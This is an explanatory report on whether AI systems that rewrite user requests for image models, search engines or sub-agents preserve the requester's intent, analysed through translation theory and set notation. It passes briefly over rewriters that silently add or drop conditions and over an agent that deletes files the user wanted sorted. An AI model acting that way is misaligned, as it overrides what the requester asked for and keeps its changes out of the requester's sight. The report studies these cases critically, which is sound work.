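# When an AI Rewrites a Request: What Counts as Preserving the Requester's Intent

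## How an AI comes to rewrite a request

In request rewriting, an AI system rewords a person's request before another model, tool or agent acts on it. The person types a few words into an image generator, a search box or a chatbot. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, lengthens, shortens or rearranges the request, and the next component receives the new version. Many users never see this happen. The problem of intent preservation is whether the new version still asks for what the person wanted.

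The chain has three roles. The requester is the person who makes the original request; writers on agency and on AI alignment call this person the principal. The rewriter is the AI system that rewords the request. The executor is whatever acts on the reworded version, such as an image model, a search engine, a software agent or, occasionally, a person.

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, wrote the chain down as two steps. A rewriter takes the user's message u, the conversation so far H and a fixed set of instructions P, and produces a new message u′. A chatbot then answers the new message:

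u′ = rewriter(u, H, P)

m′ = chatbot(u′, H)

In one study, a rewriter reworded messages from real conversations in which the user had shown dissatisfaction with the answer. One of those messages was just "Ruleta Casino". The rewriter first had to judge whether a message needed no change, some change or heavy change. It also had to keep the user's intent and list its assumptions, because some messages contain too little for anyone to work out the user's need without assuming something.

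### Where rewriting happens today

AI rewriting is easiest to observe in image generation. In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation*, a developer requests an image "of gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". A general language model revises this prompt (the text that goes into a model) and passes the revision to the image model. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, though the original wording could equally have meant that the cat wears it, and describes two cute, friendly animals in a heartwarming style. Google's video generator Veo has a similar step, which can add camera motions, transcription and sound effects, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*.

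Search, by contrast, usually shortens the request. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on immune cells. ChatGPT might send a search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025", which contains a name the researcher never typed.

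Rewriting a request involves more steps before a long research task. ChatGPT's deep research feature reads large numbers of sources and can take tens of minutes, so a wrong start wastes a lot of time. An intermediate model first asks the user clarifying questions, then combines the original question and the replies into a more detailed prompt for the research model. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, developers who use the research models through OpenAI's API get neither the clarifying questions nor the rewriting, so they must build these steps themselves or do without them.

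Some tools rewrite a request because the requester wants a rewrite. Anthropic's *Prompt improver* describes a tool that takes a prompt template (a prompt with blanks for later inputs) and returns a longer one, with labelled sections, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. Unlike with most other kinds of rewriting, the developer can read the result before using it.

Agents that hand work to other agents also routinely rewrite requests. In a passage by Anthropic that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in 2025, a lead agent splits a query into subtasks and describes each one to a sub-agent, which needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In Anthropic's toolkit for building such systems, a sub-agent normally starts without the earlier conversation. The lead agent writes it a prompt and passes on nothing else. (The exception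 is a "fork", a sub-agent that copies the whole conversation.) If the lead agent leaves a condition the requester stated out of that prompt, the sub-agent will usually have no way of knowing about it.

### The Seattle skyline

Microsoft published an unusually clear example that shows a request next to its rewrite. It used DALL-E 3, an image model that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service and retired on March 4, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a language model enriched every prompt to get more diverse and higher-quality images "while maintaining intent". Customers could not turn off this step, which also included the provider's safety guidance. OpenAI's current image tool still revises prompts in much the same way.

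The request was "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The image model received four sentences, and six words had become 86.

| | In the request | In the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | watercolor painting | watercolor painting, soft and vivid |
| Subject | Seattle skyline | Seattle skyline, as an urban panorama |
| Light | nothing | a setting sun, warm hues, a play of light and shadow |
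| Landmark | nothing | the Space Needle, prominent against the sky |
| City | nothing | scattered high-rise buildings, lush green parks |
| Surroundings | nothing | the blue water of Puget Sound, a snow-covered Mount Rainier in the distance |

The rewrite keeps everything the requester wrote, but some of its additions change the picture more than others. High-rise buildings appear in almost any skyline, and most people who picture Seattle's probably picture the Space Needle too. The setting sun is a real choice, because the request also allowed noon, midnight or drizzle. Adding Mount Rainier affects the viewpoint as well. The mountain lies southeast of the city, so putting it behind the buildings determines roughly where the painter stands. The process is partly random, as Microsoft notes, so the same six words could have produced different scenery another time.

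### What the words allow and what the person wants

Two sets make it possible to state exactly what changed. For a request R, the worded set, W(R), contains all outcomes that the words allow. Here, those are all watercolor paintings of the Seattle skyline, at any hour, in any weather, from any side, and of any quality. The intended set, I, contains all outcomes that the requester would accept as what they asked for. This notation is specific to this report.

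Two people who type the same six words share a worded set, W(R), but may have quite different intended sets, because I depends on the person. Neither set has exact boundaries, and nobody could list all the members of either. People could disagree about whether a grey wash with one pencil line through it is a painting of a skyline, and a requester may not know that something belongs in I until they see it. The sets are still useful for separating what someone wrote from what they wanted.

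W(R) and I are rarely the same. A clumsy, muddy watercolor of Seattle is in W(R) but, for most requesters, outside I. A result can also be in I but outside W(R). Someone who asks for a script that opens "report.csv", when the file is actually named "reports.csv", will accept a script that opens the right file, even though the words of the request rule it out.

Now write R′ for the rewritten request. A rewrite narrows the request when it rules out outcomes that the original wording allowed, usually by adding detail. It widens the request when it lets in outcomes that the original wording ruled out, usually by dropping or softening a condition. If A ∖ B stands for everything in A that is not in B, and ∅ for the empty set, then:

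narrowing: W(R) ∖ W(R′) ≠ ∅

widening: W(R′) ∖ W(R) ≠ ∅

The 86-word Seattle rewrite only narrows the six-word request. It excludes many pictures that would have fit the original and allows no new ones.

Widening is easier to miss because the result is often a sensible sentence. In another of OpenAI's search examples, a user asks "What are some good restaurants near me?" ChatGPT works out from the user's IP address that they are in the San Francisco area and searches for "top restaurants San Francisco". This query is wider than the request because it includes restaurants on the far side of the city, which are not near the user. It could well be the best query available, since the address may not locate the user more precisely than a city.

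A single rewrite can do both. The sample template for Anthropic's prompt improver asks a model to match a sentence to the Wikipedia article it came from and to respond with the title "and nothing else". The improved template tells the model to write out an analysis first, inside marked tags: the key concepts, a comparison with each title, a ranking of the top three with explanations. A reply containing all that was outside W(R) and is now inside W(R′), while a bare title, the one thing the original permitted, no longer meets the instructions in full. (The improved template does end by asking for the title alone, so its instructions pull against each other.)

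The improver has not necessarily failed the developer who used it. If the developer's software strips out the tagged analysis and keeps the title, and the title is right more often, the developer may accept the longer reply. In that case, the reply lies outside W(R) but inside I. If the software uses the entire reply as the title, the same template breaks the software.

The Seattle rewrite also departs from W(R), this time by shrinking it, and whether it stays inside I again depends on who asked. Suppose one requester wants something pleasant for the wall of a holiday flat. Every picture that fits the rewrite may suit this person, sunset and mountain included, in which case all of W(R′) lies inside I. A second requester is illustrating a story set on a wet November morning and did not think to mention the weather. No picture that fits the rewrite will suit this person, even though the request,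 the rewrite and quite possibly the picture are the same as in the first case.

Knowing more about the requester can help an AI rewrite a request, but the rewrite may still miss what they want. OpenAI explains that when ChatGPT's memory feature is on, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" if the user has said that they are vegan and live in San Francisco. Adding "vegan" excludes most of the restaurants that the original wording allowed. If the user is looking for their own dinner, it probably excludes only places they would have rejected, but if they are booking for visiting parents who eat meat, it may exclude the places they had in mind.

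*WeFair* (2026), a study of query rewriting for short-video search, gives the example of a user who types "crepe cake". The user's recent searches and viewing suggest an interest in videos of people eating, and their older history contains lunch recipes. Adding "eating videos" meets the current need. Adding "how to make" has some support in the user's history but changes the search into a different task, which the study counts as intent drift. Adding "dairy-free" introduces a requirement with no support in the history, which it counts as hallucination. All three additions narrow the query to results that "crepe cake" would also have allowed, so comparing W(R′) with W(R) would not distinguish the good rewrite from the two bad ones. Leaving the query unchanged would have avoided both kinds of error, but the study would still count that as a failure because this query needed a rewrite.

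### Why translation theory, and where it strains

People who build rewriters often ask them to "maintain intent," which is reasonable but doesn't specify what has to stay the same. The phrase can describe a rewriter that stays close to the wording or one that makes a good guess at what the requester needs, and the two will treat the Seattle request very differently.

Translators have been arguing about what a translation should preserve for some two thousand years. Cicero described how he turned Greek into Latin, and Jerome later gave the name "sense for sense" to translation that follows the meaning rather than the individual words. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly debated whether making a translation equivalent to its original meant matching its forms or changing them to achieve an equal function. From the 1980s, some scholars put the purpose of the translation first, and others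 defended keeping whatever in the original is foreign to its new readers. This literature is of practical use to anyone thinking about rewriters because a translator cannot keep everything, so translation theorists have to decide what to keep when something must go. Supporters of the main positions have also criticized one another's theories for decades.

Rewriting a request is only partly like translating. A translator changes the words because the readers cannot read the original, but a requester and rewriter usually share a language, and the executor could often have acted on the request as written. Since the rewriter can nearly always leave the text alone, every change needs a reason. Often the reason is that the model tends to work better with a different kind of prompt, as when a video model suited to long scenic descriptions receives six plain words. Google Cloud warns that turning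 off Veo's rewriter may affect both the quality of a video and how closely it matches the prompt.

In publishing, the author of a book and the client who commissions its translation are normally different people, and a good part of translation theory deals with conflicts between what they want. A requester is both author and client, and usually receives the result as well. This removes that conflict, although the company that runs the rewriter may have aims of its own. It also makes the exact wording matter less than it would in a poem, since hardly anyone wants a search query preserved for its own sake.

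A person who finds an odd passage in a translated novel can suspect the translator and look for another edition, but a rewritten request often goes to a machine that may not check for errors in the rewrite. OpenAI tells developers that its deep research models will not ask for missing context and will start work on whatever text they receive.

Finally, unlike a translation, a rewritten request leads to an action, such as making a picture, listing results or changing a file. The requester usually judges the result without having seen the rewritten request. Veo's rewriter, for example, returns its version only when the original prompt is shorter than 30 words, so people who write longer, more careful prompts cannot check how they were changed. Mistakes can also be harder to correct than in a translation, where a publisher can fix a bad sentence in the next printing. If an agent deletes the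 wrong folder, nobody may be able to restore it.

Even so, three views of faithful rewording still apply, each with a different standard for judging a rewrite. The first is that a rewrite must mean the same as the request, so it is compared with the original wording, and W(R′) should match W(R). The second is that it must serve the requester's purpose without betraying the requester, so it is judged by what the person wanted the result for and what they could fairly expect of whoever reworded the request. The third is that it must keep what is particular to the requester, so it is judged against whatever distinguishes this request from the one most people would have made.

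## First view: the rewrite must mean the same

Most people would say a translation has failed if it changes the meaning of the original. Translation scholars use the term "equivalence" for the relation between a good translation and its original. The encyclopedia entry *Equivalence* argues that every theory of translation needs some version of this idea, because something has to connect a translation to its original.

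On this view, a rewriter may change the words of a request as long as the new version is still a request for the same thing. Nida (1964), in *Principles of Correspondence*, makes a similar point about translation by quoting Constance West, who wrote that a translator takes on a debt and must repay it "not with the same money, but the same sum".

### What stays the same

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, distinguished formal from dynamic equivalence. A formal translation stays as close as possible to both the form and the content of the source. It translates nouns as nouns, keeps sentences whole, translates idioms literally and explains the puzzling parts in notes. If the new language needs extra words, the translator can mark them, as the King James Bible does with italics. A dynamic translation is meant to produce much the same response in its readers as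 the source did in its first readers. Nida described it as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message".

One of Nida's examples is a request. In Romans 16:16, Paul tells the Christians of Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote explaining that it was a customary greeting. J. B. Phillips's dynamic version has "give one another a hearty handshake all around". A congregation that follows Phillips may well be doing what Paul cared about, but its members shake hands instead of kissing.

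The Swiss linguist Werner Koller thought two kinds of equivalence were too few. Bolaños Cuellar (2008), in *Towards an Integrated Translation Approach*, translates Koller's list of five respects in which a translation can be equivalent to its source. The examples in the last column apply the list to requests.

| Koller's term | What the translation respects | An example in a request |
|---|---|---|
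| Denotative | the situation the text is about | which city, which file, which date |
| Connotative | level of style, social and regional color | "the boiler's bust", not "the boiler has failed" |
| Text-normative | the conventions for that kind of text | keywords for a search box, full sentences for an agent |
| Pragmatic | what the receiver is able to understand | a nickname spelled out for an agent that has never met it |
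| Formal-aesthetic | form and individual features | the rhyme in a line that the requester wants continued |

Koller held that a translation is tied both to the source text and to the conditions under which its receiver will read it. Koller also distinguished translation proper from adaptations and from rewritings within one language, so he would not have counted an AI's English rewrite of an English request as a translation. The five respects still apply to such a rewrite.

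Danica Seleskovitch, a conference interpreter who headed the Paris school for interpreters and translators, observed that spoken words vanish almost at once, but an interpreter who has understood them keeps their sense. The interpretive theory she founded divides the work into understanding, letting go of the wording (which she called deverbalization) and expressing the sense afresh. Similar advice already existed. The blog post *Danica Seleskovitch* (2009) mentions a school lesson to "translate the ideas, not the words". Seleskovitch added the claim that the wordless message takes the same form in the interpreter's mind as it does in medium- or long-term memory.

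This theory also holds that speakers put only part of their meaning into words and rely on listeners to supply the rest from shared knowledge. It distinguishes this shared meaning from any personal interpretation a listener adds. For "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", the shared meaning plausibly includes tall buildings and perhaps the Space Needle, while a sunset would be an interpretation.

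### Two checks

For requests, the equivalence view comes down to one equation:

W(R′) = W(R)

The new request must allow the same outcomes as the old one. This standard is looser than formal equivalence, since the rewriter may change the grammar and replace every word. It is stricter than dynamic equivalence, which can accept "hearty handshake" as a translation of "holy kiss" even though few greetings satisfy both.

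Two sets are equal when each lies wholly inside the other, which the symbol ⊆ expresses. The equation therefore splits into two checks:

omission check: R′ entails R, or W(R′) ⊆ W(R)

addition check: R entails R′, or W(R) ⊆ W(R′)

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Requests are neither true nor false, so here one request entails another if any outcome that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

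The omission check catches rewrites that widen the request, such as by dropping a condition. The addition check catches rewrites that narrow it, such as by adding one. This view requires both checks, because a rewriter could add twenty conditions and still pass the omission check.

| Change to the Seattle request | Omission check | Addition check |
|---|---|---|
| "Seattle skyline, painted in watercolor" | passes | passes |
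| "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline at sunset" | passes | fails |
| "Painting of the Seattle skyline" | fails | passes |
| "Oil painting of the Seattle skyline" | fails | fails |

The checks apply to a request's conditions, not its wording. Adding "or an oil painting" makes the request longer but allows more pictures, so it fails the omission check. Adding "perhaps with the Space Needle" rules nothing out, so it passes both checks, although an image model will probably then include the tower. This is a weakness of the definition, which considers only what a request permits and ignores what it makes likely.

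The 86-word rewrite that Microsoft published only narrows the request, so it passes the omission check but fails the addition check. A view of the city at noon fits the request but not the rewrite, which calls for a sunset. Deleting the sunset would not fix this, because the rewrite also adds Mount Rainier in the distance. Under the equivalence view, the rewrite therefore does not preserve the requester's intent, even if the requester would have loved the sunset.

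Koller's approach gives much the same result. Pym (1997) explains in *Koller's Äquivalenz* that Koller treated a translator's insertions, elaborations and improvements as non-translation within a translation. By that standard, most of the Seattle rewrite is new writing. Bolaños Cuellar suggests that a text is probably an adaptation once additions or omissions interrupt the match with the original for more than a sentence. Three of the rewrite's four sentences are almost entirely additions.

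### Why a requester might want this rule

The words of a request are usually the only public record of what the requester asked for, so the requester and provider can both point to them if they later disagree about a result. *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) offers some support for starting with the words. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people learn language entirely from cues that others can also observe, and that the only grounds for comparing meanings are people's dispositions to respond openly to what they can all observe.

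The rule is also easy to apply. Someone who has never met the requester can look for an outcome that fits only one of the two texts. Software can also score entailment automatically, with some error. Either check can be done before the executor acts, which matters a great deal if the request is to delete files. If a reader finds an outcome that fits only one text, it shows what the rewrite changed, as the noon picture does with the sunset. Judging whether a rewrite served the requester's purpose, by contrast, requires knowing that purpose and often waiting for the result.

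Finally, the rule keeps a rewriter from treating every short request as unfinished. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission* wanted simpler images and complained that DALL-E 3 assumed they wanted more complex ones. The user accepted rewriting for safety and objected only to the added complexity, noting that photographers often improve a picture by removing things. Once the rewriter adds scenery, a spare picture is in W(R) but not in W(R′), so the addition check protects this user without anyone having to guess their taste. Nida noticed a similar fault in translators who try so hard to be unambiguous that a plain message sounds like a legal document.

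Under a rule this strict, companies could still enrich prompts, but they would have to call it enrichment. In his review of Koller, Pym complains that theories without equivalence have no working definition of non-translation, so the word "translation" could cover any text made from an earlier one. "Maintaining intent" can likewise cover any prompt that began as the user's. A provider that accepted the distinction between maintaining intent and enrichment could mark its additions, as the King James Bible does, and let the requester strike them out.

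### The same in which respect?

Two texts are always equivalent in some respects and different in others, so someone has to choose which respects count. Koller accepted this, writing (in Bolaños Cuellar's translation) that the concept of equivalence establishes only that a relation exists between two texts, and that the nature of that relation must be defined separately. The Russian scholar Shveitser objected that a demand for equivalence has no content until someone supplies that definition. Koller wanted translators to rank the five kinds of equivalence for each text but, as Pym notes, said very little about how to do so. Pym suggests that the purpose of the translation could settle the ranking. That would mean relying on skopos theory, which treats equivalence as only one of the goals a translator might have.

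Suppose a tenant tells an assistant, "Let my landlord know the boiler's bust again and I'm fed up." A rewriter turns this into "Write to the landlord to report a repeated boiler failure and express dissatisfaction." The rewrite keeps the facts but loses the tone, so the landlord may get a much politer letter than the tenant intended. If the assistant were only booking a plumber, losing the tone would not matter.

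A defender of the view can reply that the two checks already specify how the rewrite must match the request: the same outcomes must count as doing what each asks. This standard suits requests because the executor's job is to produce an outcome. Tone still matters where it changes which outcomes count, as it does if "fed up" calls for a blunter letter than "dissatisfaction" does. Because the standard is set before the rewriting, a rewriter cannot produce whatever it likes and then look for some respect in which the result matches.

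Nida's dynamic equivalence suggests preserving the effect on the receiver instead. Munday (2016), in *Semantic and communicative translation*, reports that the British translation scholar Peter Newmark called success in achieving equivalent effect "illusory". Other critics asked how anyone could measure an effect, and on whom. Measuring is easier with requests than with translations, because a developer can give the original and the rewrite to the same image model and compare the pictures. But equal effect on the model is the wrong target here, because providers rewrite prompts to get a better picture than the original would have produced. The comparison would have to be with some ideal reader of the request, perhaps a competent human painter, and people would disagree about what that painter would do.

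### Symmetry and indeterminacy

The translation scholar Mary Snell-Hornby rejected equivalence altogether. In 1988 she wrote that the term presents "an illusion of symmetry between languages" (quoted in Pym 1995, *European Translation Studies, une science qui dérange*). She had also counted 58 types of equivalence in German writing on the subject. Pym replies that a term with so many meanings can hardly stand for one illusion. None of the linguists Koller cited had assumed that languages were symmetrical, and Nida's dynamic equivalence makes sense only if they are not. Koller was comparing texts in use, and two texts can serve the same purpose even if their languages categorize the world differently.

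Pym's argument is more convincing than the objection, which is even weaker when the request and the rewrite are both in English. But people and agents can still interpret the same English words differently. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a downloads folder may want the files sorted into subfolders. If the rewriter changes this to "delete unneeded files", the rewrite fails the addition check, because the original also allowed sorting. If the rewriter copies "clean up" unchanged, the rewrite passes both checks, but the agent may still delete the files.

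Quine's objection is more fundamental. He imagined a linguist among a people whom no outsider has met, without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". "Undetached rabbit part" would fit the same occasions, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. If a later answer seems to rule this out, the linguist can adjust the translations of other words until everything fits again. As Dolan (1967) summarizes the doctrine, evidence constrains translation manuals, but so loosely that conflicting manuals always fit it. More fieldwork would not help, because even a complete record of what the speakers are disposed to say would still leave more than one manual possible.

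Quine did not think working translators should change their habits. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he called the ordinary choice "very sensible" and said he would recommend no other. His philosophical point was that the evidence does not require that choice.

*Ontological Relativity*, an essay on Quine's argument, explains that interpreting another speaker of our own language raises, in theory, the same problem as interpreting a speaker of an unfamiliar one, though people rarely notice. We assume our neighbor's "rabbit" means the same as ours because that assumption works. Quine's argument therefore weakens one version of the equivalence view, in which every request has a single exact meaning behind its words and a faithful rewrite reproduces that meaning.

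Quine's argument does not show that the Seattle rewrite is as faithful as any other. His rival translation manuals must all fit everything that speakers would say, and the claim that the two Seattle prompts are equivalent fails that test. English speakers who saw a watercolor of the city at noon would agree that it is a painting of the Seattle skyline and deny that it shows a sunset. W(R) contains outcomes, and judgments like these are the evidence that every manual has to fit. Quine also held that translations can diverge less when a sentence is closely tied to what people observe, as requests for pictures are. A request to make an essay "more sincere" is tied to observation more loosely, so two careful readers could disagree about W(R) with little to settle the disagreement.

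The problem Quine raised also differs from the ordinary one that a six-word request leaves many details open. If the request does not specify noon or sunset, the requester could supply that detail, but no answer from the requester would settle Quine's question.

### When the words are wrong

The hardest cases for the equivalence view are requests that contain a mistake. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a room for "Tuesday, March 10, 2027". That date is a Wednesday, so no booking can satisfy the words, and the worded set W(R) is empty. Every rewrite passes the addition check, because W(R) contains no outcomes to exclude. Only a rewrite whose own worded set is empty passes the omission check, so under this view every faithful rewrite is also an impossible request.

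Small slips cause less trouble. Any reader takes "Seatle" to mean Seattle, so correcting the spelling leaves W(R) unchanged. For real errors, a defender of this view can follow Nida's formal translator, who keeps the odd phrase and explains it in the margin. The rewriter would pass on the date as written, with a note that the day and date do not match, and the requester would correct it. This is clearly right for the room booking, because the requester could mean Tuesday the 9th or Wednesday the 10th, and a silent correction has a fair chance of booking the wrong day.

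The reply works only if someone reads the note and can act on it. Search engines don't ask for clarification, and neither do research models that start work on whatever text they receive. The reply also doesn't help with a request that contains no error but has too little detail to be useful. The message "Ruleta Casino", from the conversations that Sarkar and colleagues studied, allows almost any response about roulette or casinos. A rewrite that passed both checks would allow exactly the same responses, including one that had already left the user dissatisfied.

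## Second view: the rewrite must serve the purpose without betraying the requester

Translators of contracts, tourist guides and instructions for use also find that matching the original is not always enough, because these texts serve a practical purpose. In the late 1970s the German translation scholar Hans Vermeer proposed judging a translation by how well it serves that purpose. He called this skopos theory, from the Greek word for purpose.

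As *A tale of two Skopos theories* recounts, Vermeer first set out Skopos theory in a 1978 article that grew out of a lecture at the University of Mainz. He published the full version in 1984 in a book with Katharina Reiß, who studied how types of text differ. Vermeer's half of the book contains the general theory, while Reiß's deals mainly with translations that have to do the same job as the original.

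### The purpose decides the method

Reiß and Vermeer (2014), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, the English edition of that book, treat translating as a kind of action. People act in order to bring something about, and how they do it matters less than whether they succeed. Someone who wants to take a friend's mind off a worry may suggest a concert, though a long walk might do just as well. The highest rule of the theory applies this to translation (Trl) and its skopos (sk):

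Trl = f(sk)

The purpose of a translation determines whether to translate, what to translate and how. A translator who wants the first chapter of Genesis to work as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words, even if the meaning is lost. If it is meant to work as literature, the translator should prioritize the receiving culture's standards of beauty, and if it is meant to inform, the translator should prioritize the meaning. Reiß and Vermeer conclude that there is no such thing as "the" translation of a text.

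They also changed the status of the source by defining any text as an "offer of information" that a writer makes to particular readers. The translator makes a new offer, about the first, to readers with different knowledge and habits. Their example is a medieval chronicle that reports a comet and the terror it caused. Its first readers took the comet for a real warning of war. A modern reader of a close translation learns about an old superstition instead, so the translator has made a different offer despite keeping the words.

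If the offer changes anyway, equivalence cannot be the general aim. Reiß and Vermeer replace it with adequacy. A translation is adequate if the translator's choices consistently fit its purpose. Goethe commissioned a plain prose version of Persian poems to work from when he wrote his *West-Eastern Divan*. The prose was not equivalent to the poetry, but it was adequate because he needed to know what the poems said. Equivalence is a special case of adequacy, in which the translation's purpose is to do in the new culture what the source did in its original culture.

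Toward the end of its general part, the book lists its rules:

1. The purpose determines the translation.
2. A translation is an offer of information about another offer of information.
3. The step from source to translation runs one way, so nobody can recover the source by reversing it.
4. A translation must be coherent in itself.
5. A translation must be coherent with its source.

The last rule ranks the others in the order listed. The second and third rules describe translations more than they instruct translators, so the ranking that matters in practice is purpose first, then coherence for the reader, then fidelity to the source.

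A text is "coherent in itself" here if readers can make sense of it in their own situation, with what they already know. In a standard English version of the *Odyssey*, a servant folds a tunic and hangs it on a peg, but modern readers know that a folded garment on a peg falls open. Reiß and Vermeer suggest that Homer had in mind a rack jutting out from the bedstead, over which a folded tunic could be laid like trousers over the back of a chair. A translator who describes such a rack makes the passage coherent for readers with different furniture.

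Schäffner explains in *Skopos theory*, an encyclopedia entry, that the fidelity rule requires only that some relationship remain between the two texts once the translator has met the higher-ranking rules. But fidelity can itself be the purpose, as when a user types six words into an image generator to find out exactly what those words produce. For that user, the first and second views lead to the same conclusion.

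### The brief

To follow the purpose, a translator has to know it. Translators call the client's statement of the purpose the brief. Schäffner reports Vermeer's position that every commission should contain an explicit or implicit statement of purpose, and that nobody can translate properly without one.

Clients often leave the purpose of a translation implicit. Christiane Nord, a German translator and translation scholar who studied under Reiß and Vermeer, gives the example of a Brazilian school report that a student needs for a scholarship application in Germany. The student does not have to explain that the university will want to understand the grades. The translator keeps it as a Brazilian report and adds an annex on the Brazilian marking system. Nord calls this a documentary translation, one that informs readers about a text from elsewhere, in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*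 (2006). An instrumental translation, such as an advertisement rewritten for a new market, works on its readers directly. The translator chooses between the two based on what they infer from the brief, which may be more than the client wrote in it.

An AI agent that hands work to another agent has the same choice. It can take the instrumental approach and write a new instruction in its own words. Or it can take the documentary approach and quote the user's request, adding notes on where the files are and that "the usual format" probably means last month's. The documentary version is longer and clumsier, but it lets the second agent see which conditions came from the requester.

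Sometimes neither the client nor the situation supplies a brief. Reiß and Vermeer say that a translator who does not know the audience cannot decide whether a given function makes sense for it, and they want the translator to consult the author as far as possible. A client who will not help must "take what they get", which is often a text that would suit many functions without meeting all its readers' needs. The phrase comes from earlier work by Nord, and *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium* (Nord, 2018) reprints it from a study of medical translators by Matilde Nisbeth Brøgger. Brøgger found the attitude behind the phrase understandable, given the time and money translators have, but warned that it might lead to problematic leaflets for patients.

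For a rewriter, this advice has an unexpected consequence. Most requests arrive without a brief, and a text that suits many functions is one with few additions. The Seattle rewrite moved the other way. Microsoft's system knew nothing about what the picture was for, and it added a sunset anyway. (Whether a rewriter should instead stop and ask is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

### Does stating the purpose help?

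Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this on a current model. They had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, using four kinds of prompt. The first only asked for a translation. The second gave the model the role of an expert news translator, and the third described the background of the article. The fourth, the brief, combined the role and background with a target audience (Chinese readers interested in world affairs) and a purpose (to convey the author's opinion, stance and arguments accurately). They wrote each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which produced 48 translations in total.

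Two professional translators marked the errors and agreed on a score for each text, starting from 10 and subtracting 0.1 to 0.5 points per error.

| Prompt | Mean score | Major style errors per text | Mistranslations in 12 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.84 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Role | 8.35 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Background | 8.30 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Brief | 8.66 | 0.5 | 3 |

The brief did best, and its lead over each of the other prompts was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the stated purpose helped, because no prompt contained the purpose alone. The gain over the role prompt could have come from the background, the audience, the purpose or the combination. The stated purpose was also close to equivalence, since it asked the model to convey an author's arguments accurately. No prompt gave a purpose that required departing from the source, which is the case skopos theory and its critics disagree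 about.

The mistranslations are relevant because the theory ranks fidelity last. There were none with the plain prompt and three with each of the others. Three errors in twelve texts is too few to support a conclusion, and the role and background prompts had just as many as the purpose prompt, so stating the purpose cannot be the distinctive cause. The study also covered only four editorials, one model and one direction of translation, and no record survives of how far the two translators agreed before they settled on a joint score.

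Automatic scores ranked the prompts in the opposite order. These scores measure how close a translation is to a single reference translation, and the plain prompt's translations came closest. Lai and Li attribute the reversal to the use of a single reference, because a translation can suit its readers better while differing more from one professional translator's wording.

Earlier results were mixed. Lai and Li cite a 2023 study by Masaru Yamada in which stating the purpose and audience made ChatGPT's translations fit the target culture better, and a 2024 study by He in which basic prompts worked better than translation briefs. It is plausible that models write better when told what a text is for, but these experiments do not establish it, and none of them involved a rewritten request.

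### Judging a request by what it leads to

For requests, the purpose view moves the test from the text to the result. Let x(R′) stand for the outcome that the executor produces from the rewritten request. The rewrite succeeds if the requester would accept that outcome as what they asked for:

x(R′) ∈ I

The worded set W(R) does not appear in this condition. A rewriter may add, drop or replace anything, provided the result lands in the intended set. Because many executors are partly random, and because the rewriter could have left the request alone, a fairer version compares two probabilities:

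P(x(R′) ∈ I) > P(x(R) ∈ I)

On this version a rewrite has to earn its place by making an acceptable outcome more likely than the original words would have.

The two views give different verdicts on several of the cases so far.

| Rewrite | Equivalence view | Purpose view |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle at sunset, for someone decorating a holiday flat | fails | succeeds |
| Seattle at sunset, for someone illustrating a wet November morning | fails | fails |
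| "Clean up" copied unchanged, for an agent that then deletes files the requester wanted sorted | passes | fails |
| "report.csv" changed to "reports.csv", the file's real name | fails | succeeds |

Most people would side with the purpose view in the last two rows. The third row is more instructive because the rewriter changed nothing and still let the requester down.

The best argument for the view is that executors read differently from people, so words that work for a person can fail for an executor. Nord gives a similar example from translation. A list of hotels in Bremen opened with a friendly German proverb meaning roughly that one sleeps as one makes one's bed. The English version used the nearest English proverb, "As you make your bed so you must lie on it", which implied that visitors should not have come. A translator who cared about the welcome would have replaced the proverb with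 something about a good night's rest after a day of sightseeing.

Nord also mentions a notice in a Swedish youth hostel that asked Germans not to get up before six, Americans not to come home after two and Italians not to sing after ten. The joke depends on stereotypes, but the director did have a single purpose, a quiet night, and needed a different sentence for each audience. A rewriter that serves several executors similarly needs to fit the wording to each one. The biotech researcher's question about cancer drugs that target CCR8 can go to a chatbot unchanged. A search engine may do better with five keywords, and a sub-agent that has not seen the conversation needs a paragraph. The ranked rules put coherence for the reader before fidelity to the source, and here the reader is the executor.

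How much rewriting this argument justifies depends on how differently the executor interprets a request from the way a person would. If a search engine handles full sentences well, or an image model produces good images from six words, the rewriter has little reason to change the request. The case for rewriting requests for them should weaken as executors get better at handling ordinary language.

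Prompt rewriting also differs from translation. Reiß and Vermeer treat the purpose as varying with the intended reader, and in their cases the person who reads the new text is usually the person it is meant for. With a rewritten prompt, the executor reads the text but the requester receives the output. The rewriter can use the executor's habits to decide how to phrase the request, but not to decide what purpose it should serve.

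### Mercenary experts

Early critics objected that a theory that puts purpose first seems to permit anything. Reiß and Vermeer practically invited this objection by writing, directly under their highest rule, that in translation "the end justifies the means", and adding only that purposes must be justifiable, or reasonable. In a 1996 essay, Anthony Pym accused the approach of producing "mercenary experts" who would fight for any purpose that could pay them. Nord (2007), in *Function plus Loyalty*, quotes the phrase in order to answer it.

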